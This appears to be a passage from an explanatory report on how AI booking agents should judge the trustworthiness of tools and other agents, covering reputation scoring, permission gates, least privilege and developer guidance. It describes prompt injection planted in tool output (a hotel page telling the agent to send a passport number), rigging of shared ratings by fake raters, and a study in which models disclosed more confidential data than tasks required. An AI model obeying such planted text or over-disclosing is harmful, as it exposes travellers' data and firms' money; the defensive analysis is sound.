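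*Version pinning* lets the agent choose when to face this risk. The agent requests a particular version instead of the latest, or stores a digital fingerprint of the tool's code and description and stops if either changes. It can then test a new version while still using the old one. However, an old version misses security fixes. Pinning also works poorly for a tool that runs on someone else's computers, since the provider can change the program or its data without changing the version number. The agent still needs to run regular test queries on such tools.

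A new tool has no track record, but an agent can start with its score from *RATED* (2026), if it has one. *RATED* scores 5,172 tools on their documentation, the credibility of their origin and whether their names match their descriptions, and marks 56.8% of them as reliable. These scores don't measure how well a tool works, so once the agent has results of its own, it should quickly come to rely on those instead.

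### Text planted in a tool's output

A tool can work correctly and still deliver text that someone else wrote to attack the agent. For example, a hotel description in the fare tool's results might include an instruction to send the traveller's passport number to an address. The agent should refuse the instruction and distrust the hotel's page, including its claims about the rooms. But the tool reported the page accurately, so the agent has no reason to doubt its prices for other hotels.

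The agent does learn that the tool passes on strangers' text unfiltered, and it should treat all such text as information to assess, never as instructions to follow. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that false claims were particularly persuasive when they appeared as the official result of a lookup tool, so planted text can benefit from the trust the tool has earned. Trust in the tool itself should also fall if its own description or code contains the instruction, or if planted text keeps appearing after the provider promised to remove it.

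### Cairn and shared records of tools

A single firm may take months to notice that a tool has changed, but other agents call the same tool every minute. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service in which agents pool ratings of tools, data sources and other agents. An agent looks up a tool before using it and rates it afterwards from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). A small language model can write the rating from the call and part of the result.

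Cairn uses the Beta formula with forgetting by the clock, so that evidence loses half its weight every three days. It then pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. If n is the total weight of the remaining ratings, the final score is

n/(n + 3) × Beta score + 3/(n + 3) × 0.5

In Cairn, one completely negative rating lowers a new tool's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. Twenty perfect ratings on the same day raise it to 0.90, but without new ratings it falls to 0.82 after three days and 0.56 after twelve. This decay suits tools that change often. It also means that a harmful tool's score, after twenty ratings of zero, would rise from 0.10 to 0.44 in twelve days if everybody avoided the tool. Cairn's score alone is therefore a poor defence against anything that an agent must not risk twice.

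In simulations by Chard and colleagues, the final scores of error-prone agents matched their true accuracy to within 0.017 on average. Agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad were caught 95% of the time. But detection depended on other agents continuing to use suspect ones. A detection measure from 0 to 1, which combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were right, was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured high-scoring partners. It fell to 0.07 when they refused everyone below a cut-off score, because the liars stopped receiving the ratings that would have exposed them.

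Malicious raters did almost no damage while they were a minority, but as they approached half of all raters, nearly every honest agent got a bad score. Anyone who can create enough fake reviewers can therefore control the scores.

Cairn's defence against planted text also has a gap. Its rules give a score of 0 to any content that tries to instruct the agent reading it. If that score is applied to the site that displayed the text, a hotel's rival could damage a review site's score by posting such instructions in a review.

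Searching the records also finds warnings less reliably than recommendations. In tests on 933 real ratings of 218 tools and data sources, Cairn put the right tool or source among its top five results 65% of the time, but only 34% of the time when most ratings of that tool or source were bad. An agent that finds no warning about a tool shouldn't conclude that the tool is safe.

In the largest trial, a language model rated three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65 and 10% below 0.35, and the model flagged 18 attempts to plant instructions. The ratings barely correlated with the agents' upvotes (0.03), so popularity did not predict the quality the model was judging. A second language model's ratings correlated closely with the first's (0.85). But neither model had independent evidence of which agents were trustworthy,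 and most of the low scores went to lazy or self-promoting comments. The trial therefore shows that Cairn can collect consistent ratings of thousands of agents, but its accuracy about real agents remains untested.

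## Should courtesy and permissions change together?

When the hotel overcharges the firm, the booking agent has to decide what the hotel's agent may still do and how to speak to it. An AI agent has good reason to make these decisions separately, though people often turn cold towards someone they no longer trust with money. A polite message costs a fraction of a cent to write and gives the hotel nothing to steal, while permission to charge the firm's card in advance can cost the firm €420.

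### What goes wrong when they are linked

Suppose the booking agent scores each hotel's agent by averaging how often its bills are right and how pleasant its messages are, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Any hotel that scores above 0.75 may charge the card in advance. A hotel with charming messages (1.0) that gets only 60% of its bills right scores 0.8 and qualifies. A hotel with curt messages (0.5) that gets 95% right scores 0.725 and doesn't. Any hotel can get a perfect tone score by having a language model write its messages, so a dishonest hotel can gain permission to charge in advance with very little effort.

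A language model that reads the whole conversation before deciding whether to release a passport number may weigh charm in much the same way as that formula, even though few designers would write such a formula on purpose.

Linking courtesy to permissions also causes trouble when trust falls. If the booking agent turns hostile, the hotel's agent may do the same, and the two can end up retaliating repeatedly, as tit-for-tat players do after one mistake. The booking agent also needs the hotel's help to find out what went wrong, for instance by seeing other guests' invoices. Hostility makes that help less likely and doesn't stop anyone from charging the card.

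The table shows how the agent could respond to the wrong bill if the firm used the hotel every week.

| | Before the wrong bill | After it | What would change it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tone** | Polite and direct | Polite and direct | Nothing to change |
| **Information shared** | Guest's name, dates, arrival time and passport number | Guest's name, dates and arrival time | Proof that the hotel needs the passport number before arrival |
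| **Spending limit** | €420 in advance | Nothing in advance, €420 on departure | Ten correct bills for the first €140 in advance |
| **Checks required** | 28% of bills, at random | Every bill, before payment | The same ten correct bills |

If the hotel gives €42 off for prepaying and each check costs €5, these restrictions cost the firm €45.60 per stay, because it loses the discount and spends €3.60 more on checks. Being rude to the hotel would add to that cost without reducing the firm's exposure.

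Courtesy is safe only if the agent doesn't treat it as a reason to volunteer information. An agent that mentions how tired the traveller will be after a day of merger talks in Madrid is being friendly, but it reveals a business secret. Courtesy also doesn't require the agent to accept a worse price.

### What developers ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company asks Claude to be courteous to agents that are not its principals "if they maintain basic courtesy also". However, Claude is "not required to follow the instructions of such agents", and it can treat them "with suspicion if it becomes clear they are being adversarial". Claude should treat instructions in web pages, tool outputs and shared emails as information to consider, and do the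 same with what its subagents send back, even if they are copies of Claude.

Claude should therefore be polite to a polite hotel agent, but the agent's politeness gives it no authority to direct Claude. Courtesy and permissions are still not fully separate, because Claude's courtesy depends on the other agent's manners. The passage also leaves open how Claude should speak to an agent it has come to suspect.

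Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), tool outputs and quoted text similarly have no authority unless someone with authority delegates it to them. OpenAI also wants its models to assess both the tool and the party at the other end, because even a reputable tool is risky if that party asks for information the task doesn't require. A hotel's agent that asked for a passport number before quoting a price would fail that test, however polite it was.

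OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also distinguishes tone, a default that can shift with context, from hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. This distinction is about how people steer a model, so it offers only indirect support, by analogy, for separating courtesy from permissions between agents. All these documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models sometimes depart from it.

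### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. Its purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies to honest programs as much as to suspect ones.

The booking agent should limit each permission to what the booking requires or what its trust in the hotel justifies, whichever is less. If the hotel's record would justify prepaying €1,000 but the stay costs €420, the limit is €420. If the agent can't justify prepaying anything after the wrong bill, the limit is zero, even though the hotel would like to be prepaid. The hotel doesn't need the traveller's home address, so the agent shouldn't share it even if the hotel's record is perfect.

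OpenAI cites least privilege as the model for how an agent should treat its own permissions. The agent and its user first agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. In one example, an agent planning a user's business trip to London proposes flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, local transport, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and waits for approval before booking. Every scope expires, and anyone the agent delegates work to must stay within it. Under these rules, a booking agent could not let a hotel spend more than the firm had allowed the agent.

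OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fixed fields, such as the allowed tools and the maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce it. This is probably the most reliable way to separate permissions from courtesy. If the firm's bank caps the card at €420, the hotel's agent can't get past the cap by persuading the booking agent, as it might if the cap were only in the booking agent's instructions.

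### The Trust-Vulnerability Paradox

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which one setting controlled both a language-model agent's attitude and its limits. One agent asked for help from another that held confidential information. In the main illustration, a project manager needs only the team's total pay for a budget, so a list of names and salaries would be an over-disclosure. The researchers set the second agent's trust to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios. The table shows how often each model revealed more than the task required in the main set-up.

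| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues report that higher trust helped agents work together and made them more successful at their tasks, but also led them to reveal too much. They call this the *Trust-Vulnerability Paradox*.

The evidence for greater success is weak. The paper doesn't define a measure of success, and the only success rates it gives, for Llama, are the same as Llama's over-disclosure rates. So we can't tell from the experiment how much useful work an agent would lose by revealing less.

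The increase in over-disclosure is better documented, but the researchers partly built it in by making the agent less strict about what it released, and more generous with detail, at higher trust settings. The results are a warning against tying permissions to a general level of trust. The researchers didn't test tone separately, so the results don't establish that a warmer attitude causes leaks by itself.

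Some of the disclosures also seem reasonable. In one scenario, a warehouse full of gold is on fire, the manager can't move the gold alone, and an employee asks for the password to get in and help. By the study's count, GPT disclosed too much in all of these conversations at medium and high trust, and in none at low trust. But a real manager might well give a trusted employee the password and change it the next day.

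The kind of request also mattered. Agents over-disclosed in 41% of conversations with urgent or unexpected requests, but in only 20% of those with impersonation attempts. Low trust did not reliably prevent over-disclosure. DeepSeek still over-disclosed 38% of the time at the lowest trust setting when the researchers connected the agents with different software.

Two defences reduced the leaks without lowering trust. One divided the confidential information among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. The other added a guardian agent that reviewed messages before they went out. At the highest trust setting, dividing the information cut Llama's leak rate from 71% to 38%, and the guardian agent cut it to 36%. At the lowest setting, dividing the information raised the rate from 5% to 15%, though the researchers attribute this to the extra messages, which they counted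 as slight exposure.

### A gate that rechecks every permission

Nipu and colleagues propose a way to grant permissions so that pleasant conduct can't make up for poor reliability. Their system scores each agent on five dimensions: whether it makes accurate statements, behaves cooperatively, keeps to its role, is accountable to other agents, and follows institutional rules. It calculates these scores with the failure-weighted formula discussed earlier, then decides permissions in three steps.

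1. It lowers the score of any dimension that depends on a weak one. If the hotel's agent scores 0.9 for cooperation but 0.3 for accuracy, and cooperation depends half on accuracy, the cooperation score becomes 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.59.
2. It combines the five scores into a composite that stays close to the lowest. In the simulation, this meant raising each score to the power of −6, averaging the results, and raising the average to the power of −1/6.
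3. It grants a permission only if the composite, and the score for each dimension that the permission specifically requires, reach thresholds that the deployer has set. It repeats the whole calculation at every interaction, and the permission lapses as soon as a score is too low.

If the hotel's agent scores 0.3 on accuracy and 0.9 on the other four dimensions, an ordinary average would be 0.78. The composite is 0.39 if all five dimensions have equal weight and the other four each depend half on accuracy. With equal weights, the composite can never exceed the lowest score by more than about 31%. A permission with the simulation's threshold of 0.55 therefore always lapses once any score falls below 0.42, so an agent whose accuracy score falls that low for cheating can't keep the permission by being more agreeable.

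Such a gate can be hard on honest agents. With a failure weight of 3, an agent that is 90% reliable on every dimension scores about 0.75 on each. If the other four dimensions depend fully on accuracy, their scores drop to about 0.56 and the composite is 0.58, just above the threshold. Unlike internet routers, the gate also doesn't use a stricter threshold for return, so an agent near the threshold could repeatedly lose and regain its permission.

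The evidence for the gate comes from a simulation of one agent's scores, which used randomly generated successes and failures and no language models. The simulation also assumes that every dimension has a check that gives some information. That is plausible for a hotel's room rates, which the booking agent can compare with the front desk's, but it is much less clear what would test the hotel agent's accountability to others. Even a relevant check can fail if it misses too many errors. If the hotel's agent misquotes 70% of rates but the check catches only one misquote in seven, the gate records 90% accuracy and leaves the permission in place.

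### Who may restore a permission

The gate recalculates at every interaction, so permissions return automatically, just as they lapse. With the simulation's settings, an agent whose accuracy had collapsed to 30% for a long time could raise its accuracy score from 0.13 back to 0.55 with 79 correct answers in a row. A fare tool could do that in a day without anyone asking why its score had fallen. This makes strategic repair easy for a party acting in bad faith.

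One safeguard is to let the agent tighten limits by itself but loosen them only within bounds that its principal has set, because loosening them wrongly can cost more. If the agent wrongly stops prepaying a hotel, the firm loses a €42 discount and can reverse the decision at the next booking, whereas it can lose €420 if the agent wrongly starts again. A dishonest hotel will also try to get the agent to resume prepaying.

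Anthropic and OpenAI apply a similar asymmetry to their models' limits. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour than about instructions that restrict it. For example, a user's message may contain text presented as coming from the operator, the business that deployed Claude. Claude can follow an instruction in that text not to swear, because it would do so if the user asked, but it should be wary of an instruction that lifts a restriction unless it can verify the source. Under OpenAI's rules, only the original user or developer can widen an agreed scope, even if the agent thinks a wider one would serve the user better.

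The firm can apply this to hotels by deciding in advance which permissions good conduct can restore. If it saves €15 per stay by using this hotel, it might let the agent prepay one night (€140) after ten correct bills and all three (€420) after 28. The amount at risk would then never exceed what the firm has saved since the wrong bill. A person at the firm would decide on larger sums and on any hotel the agent suspects of fraud. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar arrangement for valuable data. They compared it to a lock that needs two keys, which different people can hold so that deceiving one of them isn't enough to open it.

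Requiring approval for everything would defeat the purpose, because approval adds no security if users give it without checking the request. OpenAI warns that a scope so narrow that the agent needs constant confirmation can get users into the habit of approving every request.

The rule for tightening permissions needs limits too, because tightening can do harm. If the agent cancels a booking at ten in the evening, the traveller may have nowhere to sleep. A competitor could also get a good hotel suspended by forging a wrong bill. Askell and colleagues make a related point about Claude, that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. The agent can reasonably suspend new prepayments by itself, but it should keep existing bookings unless they have become dangerous. It should also tell the firm straight away and leave any permanent ban to the firm.

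### Objections to keeping them apart

If courtesy and permissions are kept separate, the hotel's staff still have reason to warn the agent that their rate feed is down, or to hold a room during a conference. The hotel's record counts towards its permissions, and an accurate warning is part of that record. The agent can also favour a good partner in ways that add no exposure, such as asking it for a quote first, or asking about an odd bill before recording a violation. But the agent can't act on a long relationship as freely as a person can. A travel manager who has known the owner for ten years might rightly prepay in an emergency that the rules didn't foresee, while an agent would have to find someone at the firm to approve it.

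Rudeness can also be evidence that an agent has been taken over. If the hotel's agent is suddenly abrupt after 200 polite messages, somebody else may be in control. The booking agent can keep its own manner constant and still learn from the hotel's, but the evidence is usually weak. If 2% of genuine messages and 10% of an attacker's are abrupt, and the chance of a takeover is 1 in 1,000, one abrupt message raises that chance to about 0.5%. This justifies a €5 phone call if an attacker could take more than about €1,000, but it doesn't justify dropping the hotel. A polite message lowers the chance only from 0.1% to about 0.09%, because attackers are usually polite too. The booking agent can therefore treat tone as a reason to check, but almost never as a reason to grant a permission.

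Politeness can mislead a party about how much it is trusted. A hotel that keeps getting friendly messages may not realise that the firm has stopped prepaying, and so may never fix its rate feed. Staying silent about this would not break Anthropic's honesty rules, under which Claude should basically never deceive anyone but may keep its opinions to itself. It would still be a poor way to treat a partner that the agent hopes to use again.

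The booking agent can remedy this by telling the hotel plainly what has changed, why, and what would change it back. It might write: "We have stopped paying in advance because your last bill was €150 above the confirmed rate. We will prepay one night again after ten correct bills. Our office will decide on any larger prepayment." Similarly, Askell and colleagues want Claude to always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. Although the hotel isn't the agent's user, notice also lets it correct the fault, dispute the claim that it overcharged, or offer the room to someone who will prepay.

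Stating the conditions also tells a cheat how long it has to behave. This does little harm as long as the amount at risk stays below what the hotel has saved the firm. The agent should still withhold some details, such as which bills it will check once it returns to random checks. If it suspects an account takeover, it shouldn't send the notice as a reply, because the attacker would read it.
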